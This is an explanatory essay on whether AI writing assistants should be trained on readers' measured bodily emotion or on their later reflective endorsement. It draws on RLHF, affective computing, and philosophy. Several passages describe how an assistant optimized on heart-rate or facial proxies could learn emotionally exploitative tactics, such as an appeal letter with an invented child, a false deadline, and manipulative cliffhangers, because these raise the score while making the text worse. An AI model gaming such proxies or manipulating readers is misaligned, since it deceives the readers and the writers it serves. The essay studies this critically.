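# Should a Writing Assistant Optimize for Measured Emotion or for Readers' Reflective Endorsement?

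## The two objectives and the signals behind them

An AI writing assistant is a language model that drafts or revises text on request. Its output matters both to the writer, who uses the assistant and sends out the text, and to the reader, who may be amused, frightened or moved to tears by it. Developers train these assistants on feedback. For writing meant to move people, they can measure readers' emotions or ask readers whether they endorse the text on reflection.

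Measured emotion is an estimate of a reader's emotional state during reading, which software computes from bodily or facial signals. The tools for this come from affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect, simulate or respond to emotion. Reflective endorsement is a reader's later approval of the way the text affected them, given after thought and with knowledge of how the text achieved that effect.

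### A short story and two appeal letters

Suppose a writer asks the assistant for help with a short story about a widower clearing out his house. People read such a story to be moved. If they cry at the end, they got what they wanted, and most would still say so a week later.

Suppose a fundraiser at a hospice charity asks for an appeal letter, and the assistant offers two drafts. Draft A tells one patient's true story vividly. This is emotional craft, the legitimate use of language and structure to move readers. Draft B tells the same story but adds an invented young daughter, a false midnight deadline, and a line implying that anyone who does not give has left the patient to die alone. This looks like affective exploitation, influence that triggers emotions to bypass or misdirect the reader's judgement.

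If volunteers read both drafts while wearing heart-rate sensors, B may well produce the bigger response, since a child and a deadline are both alarming. Suppose that a week later the researchers tell them the child was invented and ask whether they are content to have been moved that way. Many who gave money because of B would feel cheated. An assistant that learns from the heart-rate data will come to prefer B, and one that learns from the later answers will come to prefer A. With the short story, the two sources of feedback mostly agree.

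Bodily reactions and opinions can diverge in experiments. In *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026) showed 86 college students videos about COVID-19 vaccination, some of which moved between negative and positive emotion while others stayed positive throughout. The videos with emotional shifts raised bodily engagement, but they also drew more scepticism and less favourable attitudes to university vaccination policy. The students reported their attitudes straight after each video, so the study compares bodily reactions with first opinions rather than with reflective endorsement.

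Patient stories, which are closer to the hospice letter, give a weaker hint in the same direction. In *Assessing emotions conveyed and elicited by patient narratives*, readers' feelings clearly differed between accounts of cancer screening, but their intention to attend did not, probably because it was already too high for any story to raise.

### What the sensors record

Researchers commonly place a feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal is how activated it is. Terror and glee are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of the valence scale, while contentment and gloom are both low in arousal. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a study of how readers respond to literary excerpts, also separates the emotion a text expresses from the emotion it evokes. For example, a story can describe despair to its readers at length without moving them.

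Neither scale measures whether an experience was worth having. Readers of the widower story feel sad, which counts as negative valence, but they are glad to have felt that way. An assistant that optimized only for pleasant feelings would write that story badly.

Bell, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Self-Report*, review the main signals as consumer researchers use them. Most of the table follows their account.

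| Signal | What the device picks up | What it is an index of | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweat on the palm or fingers, through a small current between two electrodes | Arousal | Room temperature, humidity, caffeine, deep breathing |
| Heart rate | Speed of the heartbeat, from a watch, headset or electrodes | Arousal when it rises, attention when it slows | Physical effort, fitness, medication |
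| Pupil size | Pupil diameter, from an eye camera | Arousal or mental effort | Brightness, distance of the page |
| Facial movement | Muscle activity, from electrodes or video | Valence | Speech, concentration, bad lighting |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest and for how long | Visual attention only | Page layout, the reader's purpose |

Skin conductance is the cleanest index of arousal because only the sympathetic nervous system, which drives the "fight or flight" response, controls the sweat glands. The system that calms the body also affects the heart and pupils. A skin conductance recording shows a slowly changing level with quick peaks after something new or upsetting. Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, estimate that about one in ten people show no variation in skin conductance. For everyone else, it doesn't measure valence,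 so delight and fury can produce the same trace.

Heart rate is harder to interpret because it speeds up under arousal but slows when a person takes in something new, so Lee and colleagues treated slowing as a sign of attention. Heart rate does follow stories to some extent. *Fluctuation in Pupil Size and Spontaneous Blinks Reflect Story Transportation* describes an experiment with Andersen's *The Ugly Duckling* in which one group rated their arousal line by line and a second group listened to a recording. Peaks in the first group's ratings matched changes in the second group's heart rate variability.

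*Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) explains that pupils shrink in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and widen with arousal and mental effort. Studies summarized by Bell and colleagues matched pleasant and unpleasant pictures for arousal and found that pupils widened for both, although some researchers in the 1960s had taken a wide pupil as a sign of liking. Mental effort is also a problem for a writing assistant that uses this signal, because a badly built sentence can widen a reader's pupils just as a sad one can.

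Of these sources, the face gives the best measure of valence. Electrodes can record the brow muscle used to frown and the cheek muscle used to smile, and software can estimate similar movements from video. Frowns are harder to interpret when people are reading stories. One study recorded the frown muscle of sixty students as they read about characters who behaved well or badly and then had good or bad luck. In one story, a driver soaks a pedestrian on purpose and later runs out of petrol. The students' frown responses reflected both what they imagined the character felt and whether they thought the character deserved it. So a reader who frowns at the hospice letter may be sharing the patient's pain or may be annoyed with the charity.

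Gaze shows where a reader looked. Winkler and Appel leave eye-tracking out of their review of emotion measures because it mainly reflects thinking. Readers linger on sentences they find beautiful and also on sentences they cannot understand. *Understanding emotional and behavioural responses through physiological signal analysis* (2026) notes that even the signals that do relate to emotion provide no unique signature for each emotion.

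Emotional responses are harder to trace to their source in text than in film. A film runs at the same speed for everyone, so a peak in the recording can be matched to a scene. Readers go at their own pace, skip and turn back, so researchers reveal the text one segment at a time and log how long each segment takes. Without a method like this, a developer would know that the hospice letter moved people but not which sentence moved them.

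### How feedback becomes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write many texts, for instance hundreds of pairs of appeal letters. They collect a score for each letter or a preference within each pair. Then they train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a text would score. They need one because training uses far more drafts than people could judge.

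A common type of reward model gives each text a number, *r*, and turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that people prefer one text to the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two letters have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring letter's chance to about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write the kinds that score high. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

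Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant on pairs of texts, with one marked as the winner, to make the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the starting model.

Neither procedure depends on where the scores come from, so they can come from implicit feedback, which is information about a person's reaction gathered without asking. For example, in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to question chatbots about topics of their choice, and recorded their mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze. In one version of the task, participants saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.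 Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. When the researchers used the predictions to train eight language models with DPO, the improvement in answer quality nearly tripled.

These are signals of attention, and the mouse data contributed more than the eye-tracking data. For a writing assistant, the most important detail is that the reward model had to predict people's stated preferences, so behaviour served as evidence about a judgement. Training on measured emotion can drop the judgement and maximize the bodily measurement instead. Training on reflective endorsement keeps a judgement as the target, but uses one made later, with better information.

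All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters. Lambert describes reward models the same way and devotes a chapter to what happens when training pushes too hard on them. Part of the problem is arithmetic. If a letter's score is its real merit plus an error, picking the highest-scoring letters favors both merit and error. When the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in score is a gain in merit, which is tolerable.

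Optimizing for heart rate becomes harmful when the error in the signal can grow more than the letter's merit. A charity has only so many true facts about one patient. Once the assistant has found the best way to tell them, any further rise in readers' heart rates has to come from something else, such as invented children, which are easy to add. Such inventions make the letter worse while raising its score, so past a certain point the developer's charts keep improving as training does more harm. Using heart rate once to choose between two honest drafts does little damage of this sort, but thousands of rounds of training against it can do much more.

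Readers' later judgements also contain errors. A bland letter might get decent ratings a week later because it gives readers nothing to regret, and an assistant optimized strongly enough for those ratings could learn to write bland letters every time.

### Testing, adapting and training

Emotion data can enter the work at different stages, and the stage decides who feels the effects.

A writer can use the data to test a finished draft. Advertisers already have software that does this by predicting the response instead of measuring it. Spot and Web's *L'IA misura le emozioni degli spot* (2026) reports that the research company System1 has a tool, built on 18 million reactions, that analyses up to a hundred videos at once and forecasts how consumers will feel. MediaPost's *AI Tool Uses Human Emotion To Predict Ad Outcomes* (2026) describes predictions that arrive within minutes. After such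 a test, the writer still decides what to do and can discard a draft that scored high.

A system can also adapt its words to one person in real time. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against the opinions of 24 people in virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the participant's own heart-rate and pupil data after each turn, with instructions to infer that person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. The comparison conversations lacked both the data and the instructions, so the data alone may not account for the gap. The researchers also regard the signals as ambiguous cues rather than measurements of emotion.

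Of the uses of measured emotion, training is the one that affects what an assistant prefers to write. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned an image generator on real consumer reactions. Its advertisements often matched or beat human-made ones, except where a product needed to stand out through surprise. Once a writing assistant is trained this way, the reactions of a few hundred test readers shape every later draft, and nobody has to wear a sensor again. This affects writers who may not know that anyone collected emotion data and readers who never agreed to supply any.

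## The case for optimizing measured emotion

The case for training an assistant on readers' emotions starts with the purpose of stories and speeches, which two of the best-known theories tie closely to the audience's feelings. If someone writes the widower story to make readers grieve a little, signs of grief while they read are evidence that it worked.

### Moving people as the aim

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle counts pathos, the feeling a speaker stirs in an audience, as one of three means of persuasion, alongside the speaker's character and the argument. In the *Poetics*, he defines tragedy partly by its effect of arousing pity and fear and so bringing about a catharsis of those emotions. Scholars still dispute whether catharsis means purging the feelings, purifying them or coming to understand them, but on any of these readings a tragedy fails if it doesn't move its audience.

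Much of the *Poetics* is advice on arousing pity and fear, and Aristotle ranks plots by how well they do it. The fall of a thoroughly wicked man stirs neither feeling, so he recommends a decent but flawed person whose mistake ruins them. As proof, he says that plays with unhappy endings seem the most tragic on stage when they are performed well. He admits that some people rank plays that reward the good and punish the bad above these, and he attributes that ranking to the weakness of audiences. Spectators wished for such endings but were more moved by unhappy ones, and Aristotle favored the unhappy ones.

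Tolstoy's *What Is Art?* (1898) supports the case for measuring readers' emotions with sensors even better. Tolstoy says an artist uses words, sounds or other outward signs to pass on a feeling so that other people feel it too. He calls this infection and holds that, leaving aside whether the feeling is worth spreading, the stronger the infection, the better the art.

Tolstoy also judged the content of art by its moral and religious worth, and condemned most of his own fiction on those grounds. Aristotle wanted pity and fear to come from the plot, and dismissed playwrights who used stage effects to produce something merely monstrous. Both theories support checking whether a text moves people, but neither man would have been satisfied with a score that measured only intensity.

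### More feedback than ratings can supply

Measured emotion would also supply far more data than users' ratings do. Only 1–3% of users give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to figures that Chang and colleagues cite, and asking more often can annoy people. The few who respond can also skew the training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on "Love Reactions", which users leave by pressing and holding on an answer. The model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely react that way to being refused. Measured emotion may not remove this bias, since a sensor might pick up the same annoyance at a refusal.

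Companies can also learn from clicks and copied text, which cost almost nothing to collect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify two problems with these signals. A person may be delighted with an answer and never copy it, so the absence of an action does not show dislike. People also copy factual answers often but seldom copy conversation, however much they enjoy it. Both problems are smaller with bodily recordings because the sensor runs whether or not the reader acts. A flat trace during the third paragraph of the hospice letter may suggest that the reader felt little, which a developer could not infer from an unpressed button.

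Sensor recordings also provide much more data per reader. If a hundred volunteers each rate a thirty-sentence letter, the developer gets a hundred numbers, but recording their responses as they read it one sentence at a time gives three thousand. These are less informative than the opinions of three thousand people, since each reader contributes thirty of them, but they can show which sentence moved readers.

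*StandUp4AI* (2025), which introduces a collection of stand-up recordings, notes that comedians rely on live testing to refine their phrasing and timing. A comedian who hears silence after a line can change it the next night, whereas a review that calls the show "uneven" is much harder to act on. *ManzaiSet* (2025) used recordings of 207 people watching Japanese comedy to check whether each viewer made a sound within three seconds of the start of each of 77 comic moments. This linked responses to particular moments, but the study found no significant differences between types of joke, such as wordplay and exaggeration. Data like this could show a writer where people laughed, but not what kind of joke to write next.

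Measuring emotion requires no effort from the audience. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers and crash into things. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, and they knew only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A neural network learned to infer from their faces which events were good or bad, and could use live reactions to improve the taxi's driving.

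The signal was weak, however. When six of the researchers tried to rank the events by watching the faces, five did better than chance, but only one by a convincing margin. Cui and colleagues expect such reactions to be less informative per minute than deliberate feedback. The argument from density is that many more minutes of these reactions are available.

### Reactions people do not choose

People can misreport their taste, but they have less control over their bodies. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses an extreme case, the brain's automatic electrical response to seeing something go wrong. Sweating palms are nearly as hard to produce on demand. A smile is easier to fake, especially for someone who knows they are on camera, so the argument is weaker for smiles.

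Readers have reasons to misreport what they feel. Tolstoy describes a day when peasant women singing at the house lifted everyone's spirits, though nobody thought to call their singing art. That evening, a fine pianist played a late Beethoven sonata to guests who were visibly bored but praised its depth because the occasion required it.

Marquis (2015), in *Allowing for social desirability in reception studies*, found something similar in interviews with 55 readers of self-help books in French-speaking Belgium. Nearly three-quarters began by defending themselves against what they took to be the general opinion of such books. One woman said repeatedly through most of her interview that self-help got on her nerves, then described a book she had read six times in a year. An assistant trained on her first answers would have learned not to write such a book for her.

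A larger experiment compared what people say about a story with what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. They told half the participants that an AI had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups spent about the same time reading, and the amount they would give up from a fifty-cent bonus to read the ending differed by only 0.2 cents on average. Even the 36% who said they valued human writing more would pay no less for the story with the AI label.

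A defender of measured emotion can argue that the label affected readers' ratings, but their behaviour depended on the text. However, that behaviour was measured in time and money, which are not emotions. The people who saw the AI label were also less likely to remember a detail of the story, so they may have read it differently. And a reader who cares who wrote a story is not obviously making a mistake.

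Stated and actual tastes also differ for reasons other than vanity. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, a field study of online DVD rentals, found that customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, for significantly longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films. The customers ordered in private, and they seem to have planned for a more serious evening than they ended up having. Someone who favours measured emotion will trust what customers chose that evening over what they had planned, but someone who favours reflective endorsement can reply that the plan was the better guide to what they valued.

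### Drawings that made people smile

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other things as a series of pen strokes. They believed they were the first to improve a generative deep-learning model with this kind of feedback.

Sketch RNN turns a list of 128 numbers, *z*, into a drawing. Engineers call the set of all such lists a latent space, and each list is a point in it. A random point may produce a decent cat or a scribble.

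To find out which expressions meant approval, the researchers first asked seven people to rate 30 sketches in front of a webcam. Higher ratings went with contentment and amusement (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55), and lower ones with concentration and sadness (−0.58 and −0.41). Then 28 people looked at 334 sketches on a web page that recorded their faces. Software scored each expression and compared it with that person's average, because some people look gloomier at rest than others.

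With these recordings the researchers trained a value function, *D*, which predicts from a point in the latent space how people will react to the drawing it produces. They then trained a second network, the generator *G*, to take a random point and move it somewhere with a better predicted reaction. Its training minimizes the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log D(G(z))$$

which shrinks as the predicted reaction improves. "Better" here meant more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. Sketch RNN kept its old drawing skills, and the generator steered it towards the parts of the space where it drew more pleasing things. This took only 63 to 69 examples of each kind of sketch.

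The researchers ran two double-blind tests, mixing drawings from the original and the steered system in random order. In the first, 76 people looked at 536 sketches while their own webcams recorded them. The steered drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended directions, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the second test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches. They preferred the steered system's drawing 2,843 times (62% of those choices) and the original's 1,770 times.

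Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that facial expressions were a noisy signal. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, and some smiled at their own faces in the webcam window. One participant smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. People also looked sadder as they saw more sketches during a session.

The method probably worked despite the stray smiles because most of them were unrelated to the drawings. Someone who grins at their own face will do so whichever sketch is on the screen, which adds noise to the comparison without favouring any sketch. Errors tied to the drawing are more dangerous, because a generator can learn to produce drawings that cause them. For instance, the steered system drew cats with larger, smiling faces. These may have been better drawings, or people may smile back at a smiling cat.

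That is why the second test matters. The smiles guided the training, but the claim that the drawings improved rests largely on people's stated preferences. The drawings are also an easy case for measured emotion, since few people will regret smiling at a drawing of a crab. The hospice letter uses readers' feelings about death to ask them for money, so their immediate reaction leaves much more doubt about whether they would endorse the letter on reflection.

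### From faces to reading behaviour

Researchers had already improved language models with users' edits, replies and clicks before Chang and colleagues tested mouse movements and webcam gaze in June 2026. Their data, from 1,336 tasks done by 59 online workers, measure attention, not emotion. Together, the mouse and gaze data raised the accuracy of the predictions to 64%. The mouse data contributed more, since accuracy fell to 61% without them and to 63% without the gaze data. The researchers' explanation is that people have to scroll to read a long answer and tend to finish the ones they like, so the mouse data show how far they got.

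Gaze data helped even less in training. The researchers had another language model score answers from one to ten, before and after DPO. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and adding mouse data raised the gain to 0.35. This near-tripling is the paper's headline result, and it came from a version without gaze data. With gaze included, the gain was only 0.19, apparently because the reward model had learned some of the noise in the webcam tracking. So the predictor that used gaze was slightly better at predicting people's preferences but less useful for training. A developer who adds a heart-rate or face signal could have the same problem.

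Training on the workers' own stated choices produced a gain of just 0.11. The gap may not be entirely due to behaviour being a better guide than opinion, because the researchers had to train differently on the stated choices, which lacked the confidence levels that came with the predictions.

This reward model also has a practical limit: it needs a person's mouse movements as input, so every new round of training needs people to read the new answers. The value function for sketches needed only the point in the latent space. An assistant trained on emotion at scale would similarly need a model that predicts readers' feelings from the text alone. That would take much less human effort, but training could then lead the assistant into kinds of writing that no reader has ever reacted to.

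### Following a curve

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Rutgers University and Netflix, is the most developed version of the idea for stories. It changes what the assistant aims for, based on the observation that the intensity of readers' emotions varies over the course of a good story. Suspense builds and eases, and a joke needs a set-up.

Their system uses three language models. One, the measure model, stands in for the reader and scores each point in a text from 0 to 100 for suspense or humour. The researchers ran it over 4,012 clips of stand-up comedy and 1,733 human-written stories to get a curve for each. They then trained a small steering model on these curves to predict what level the next segment of an unfinished story should reach. Guided by this target, a larger model writes six possible segments. The measure model scores all six,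 and the system keeps the one closest to the target, then repeats the process.

In one of their examples, language models continue a comedian's routine about the roundabout way schools now teach arithmetic. The comedian spends the next passage on more set-up and delivers the punchline in the one after, comparing the method to making a guest at the front door walk round to the back. An ordinary model put a punchline in both passages, as such models did in nearly every segment. The steered version saved its punchline for the second passage, as the comedian had.

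Across both kinds of text, steering brought the curves 12% to 35% closer to those of the human originals and largely preserved the coherence of the stories. Simpler methods did worse. Instructions to let the suspense rise and fall naturally brought no significant improvement. Training the writer model directly on human stories sometimes matched the curves, but it reduced coherence by up to 30%.

These "readers" are language models, and the study used no sensors. To check them, the researchers asked ten native English speakers to rate suspense or humour segment by segment. Differences of less than ten points between the measure model's scores were a poor guide to what people felt, but agreement was much better for gaps above twenty. The researchers also asked groups of five people which of two continuations better followed the ups and downs of the human original. On pairs picked for their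 large score gaps, the majority's choice matched the measure model's 82.5% of the time for suspense and 72.2% for humour. The team did not run a full human comparison of the finished stories, so the reported improvement depends on a measure that tracks large changes in human feeling but misses small ones.

The choice of target matters more for the case for measured emotion than the size of the improvement. Suppose the steering model asks for a suspense level of 40, and three drafts score 35, 60 and 90. A system that maximizes emotion keeps the draft that scored 90. Li and colleagues' system minimizes the distance between a draft's score, *r*, and the target, *h*:

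$$|r - h|$$

So it keeps the draft that scored 35. Under this rule, an assistant gains nothing by making every paragraph more alarming than the last, because overshooting counts against it as much as falling short.

Setting a target partly addresses the worry about proxies, because the system is not rewarded for pushing the score ever higher. A target also fits Aristotle's view better than intensity alone does, since he wanted a particular pattern of feeling that the plot had earned. Defenders of measured emotion would have a stronger case if they adopted one.

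Sensors could supply the missing responses from human readers. Frey, Ostrin and colleagues (2020), in *Physiologically Driven Storytelling*, had already built a tool for interactive fiction that changes with the reader's bodily state. A developer could record such signals from people reading stories they loved, then train an assistant to write stories that produce similar patterns. The writer could also keep some control by choosing among several versions of a story. Li and colleagues' system produced three versions from a single opening about a worm in an apple and the toys that wave to it. All three had the same happy ending but different patterns of suspense.

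However, a person, not a sensor, still has to decide which texts are worth imitating. Li and colleagues took their curves from human writing that they considered good. A charity might take its curves from the appeal letters that raised the most money, and some of those may have worked in the same way as draft B. Matching a curve also doesn't restrict how the assistant produces the emotion. If the curve has a jolt in the fourth paragraph, the assistant can create it just as well with an invented daughter as with a true fact about the patient.

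## The case for optimizing reflective endorsement

The case for reflective endorsement is that a reader's later, better-informed opinion of a text has more authority than their measured emotional response. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard offer accounts of where such authority could come from.

### Wanting to be moved

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that craving not to lead him to smoke. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire, and he calls the wish for a particular first-order desire to lead to action a second-order volition. His best-known example is a drug addict who hates being addicted. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on his strongest desire, but it moves him against his will. Frankfurt contrasts him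 with a "wanton", an addict with the same desires who does not care which of them he acts on.

Training on measured emotion alone treats readers as wantons, because the data record what moved them but not whether they wanted to be moved by it. Frankfurt first applied this idea to action and later extended it to feelings. In *Identification and Externality* (1977), he describes a man who flies into a rage during a friendly conversation and says afterwards that he wasn't himself. Frankfurt takes the excuse seriously, since he thinks a feeling can occur in someone without being fully theirs.

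Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. On her view, an impulse becomes a reason only if the person endorses it on reflection. They test it against their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a parent, a nurse or simply a human being. She also requires theories of morality to be transparent, meaning that people who learned the true explanation of their moral motives should still find those motives justified.

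A reader who wept over draft B of the hospice letter and gave money, but now resents it, is a hard case for Frankfurt's theory. While reading, the donor wanted to help the little girl and was glad to be the sort of person who wanted that, so the two levels of desire agreed. The problem was a false belief, which a theory about how desires fit together does not rule out. Korsgaard's transparency condition, applied to a letter, handles the case better, because the donor's pity seemed a good reason to give only while they did not know what had caused it.

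Suppose the widower story disturbs a reader so much that they put it down twice, but months later they are grateful because it got them to talk to their own father about his house and his will. Sensors would have recorded the reader's distress that evening. Frankfurt can say that the reader wanted to stop but also wanted to be someone who could face the subject. If the second wish came only months later, though, his theory does not settle whether the reader's earlier or later wishes should take priority. Korsgaard would ask whether the distress had a place in a life the reader values, and it did if the reader cares about being a good son or daughter.

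Gary Watson raised a well-known objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is still only a desire, so why should it count as what the whole person wants? A reader's only reason for wishing they didn't cry at romance novels might be that their friends sneer. Korsgaard's test handles this objection better because it requires a reason that the person can endorse. A developer who collects endorsements should therefore ask readers why they approve or object, since "the child was invented" is a much better objection to a letter than "my friends would laugh at me".

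### The reader who cannot stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a similar inner conflict mathematically. They begin with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host may see the empty bowl and refill it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Online platforms make the same mistake when they infer what users want from what users do, and can make it even if they care only about users' happiness.

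In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Suppose a writer publishes a serial in an app, in short instalments that the assistant helped to draft. Four quantities describe a reader's session:

- *v̄*, the value of an average instalment to the deliberate self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *W*, the value of whatever else the reader could have done in the same time.
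- *q*, the span: the probability, after each instalment, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness: the probability that an instalment hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one without consulting the deliberate self.

The session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is getting something out of the serial, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) instalments on average. In the second, it has had enough, but the reader continues for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) instalments on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. The expected length of the session, *T*, and its net worth to the deliberate self, *S*, are therefore

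$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the deliberate self anticipates this and never opens the app. The app's developers can observe *T*, their measure of engagement, but not *S*.

With *W* set at 1, here are four versions of the serial:

| Version | *v̄* | *q* | *p* | Instalments read (*T*) | Net worth to the reader (*S*) |
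|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With cliffhangers | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| With a richer plot | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

The cliffhangers and the richer plot both lengthen the session from five instalments to eight. Compared with the original, the cliffhangers reduce what the reader gains by more than half and the richer plot increases it by more than half, but a developer who records only session length cannot tell the two changes apart. If the assistant keeps adding cliffhangers until *p* reaches five-sixths, readers get through ten instalments and gain nothing. If it adds any more, they delete the app, so engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero.

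Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the content that serves people best, it must be more moreish, have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The version with cliffhangers is more moreish. The padded version has a longer span and a lower value, since it takes ten instalments to deliver less than the original did in five. Kleinberg and colleagues' own example of this second problem is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

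They show that some moreishness can benefit readers. Suppose each cliffhanger also makes the serial more enjoyable, so that *v̄* rises by 0.8 × *p*. The reader now does best at *p* = 0.5, where they read six instalments and *S* is 6, better than the original. Engagement peaks at a *p* of about 0.9, where they read nearly fourteen instalments and *S* has fallen back to zero. If no version is very moreish and all have about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing what readers get. So someone who favours measured emotion can accept this mathematics and argue that these conditions hold for most good writing.

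The results are proofs about an idealized user, with no data from real users. They also concern how much people consume, so they don't apply directly to a single hospice letter, which has no next instalment. But a text could still, as in the model, take a reader past the point where their own judgement would have stopped them. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. Their model shows what follows from that assumption, but defending it requires an argument like Korsgaard's.

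The model does show how useful a few well-chosen questions can be. Suppose readers of the cliffhanger version report that they wanted about five instalments but read eight. The three extra instalments equal *p*/(1 − *p*), so *p* must be 0.75, which could not be worked out from session lengths alone, however many were collected. Surveys produce far less data than observation, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to decide how far to trust engagement. They also warn against simply minimizing regret, since regret would be zero if people never opened the app.

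### A definition, and what it leaves out

Kanwal and Tran (2026) formally define reflective endorsement in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems inevitably change what people want, so developers should set limits on that influence instead of treating people's preferences as fixed. Reflective endorsement is one of five limits they propose.

They write τ for a trajectory, the whole course of an interaction: what happened, what the system did and how it presented things, and what the person believed and wanted at each step. The person's preferences at the end, at time *T* (here a moment, not a session length), are θ with a subscript *T*. From that later standpoint the person looks back, and the quantity *D* measures how dissatisfied they are. It is high if they would now prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A system meets the condition when

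$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\,\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where ε is the amount of later dissatisfaction that the developer is prepared to tolerate.

The phrase "readily available revision" makes the test comparative. For the donor who resents draft B, the obvious revision is draft A, which the charity could have sent. The grateful reader of the widower story could also have been given a gentler version, but wouldn't have wanted it. A reader who only wishes that people did not die in hospices has no complaint against the letter, because no revision could have changed that.

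The inequality also serves only as a limit. Kanwal and Tran's system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being, but must keep later dissatisfaction below ε. Once regret is below ε, an assistant under such a rule gains nothing by reducing it further, so it is under less pressure to write bland letters that nobody could regret. If a developer made endorsement the whole objective, that pressure would return.

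The definition has two gaps. First, it does not require the person to know how the text worked, so a donor who never learns that the daughter was invented may stay satisfied forever. Kanwal and Tran partly address this with a separate limit that forbids a system from making people's relevant factual beliefs less accurate. Second, the definition does not exclude cases where the text itself shaped the person's later judgement. Sufficiently powerful propaganda could create readers who endorse it, and a third limit, on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, is meant to prevent this. Whether later judgement deserves trust even with these safeguards is a separate and harder question.

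Kanwal and Tran present their scheme as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open three questions that anyone training a writing assistant this way has to settle: how long to wait, how to obtain the person's verdict and which parts of the experience count as revisable.

### Asking people while they scroll

People might not answer such questions at all. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that puts short prompts for reflection inside YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It displays a question when a clip's fit with a preference is unclear, and occasionally summarizes what the person has been watching. To match the feed to these preferences, it removes unwanted videos, inserts wanted ones, and simulates views and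 likes in the background to steer YouTube's algorithm.

Fifteen people took part, most of them recruited from a university. Eight used Compass, and seven used a stripped-down version in which they had to open a separate page to set their preferences or realign the feed. The researchers encouraged each person to complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Outcome | Compass | Stripped-down version | Significant? |
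|---|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Share of the feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Usability, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 | No |

Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The feeds also did not differ significantly in variety or in how well they followed "Avoid" preferences.

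The clearest result is that people refined their preferences more when they were asked inside the feed than on a separate page. Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them inside the feed. The seven people with the separate page made one refinement between them, and one of them forgot that the system existed. These seven had created about as many preferences as the Compass users, so they do not seem to have cared less about what they watched.

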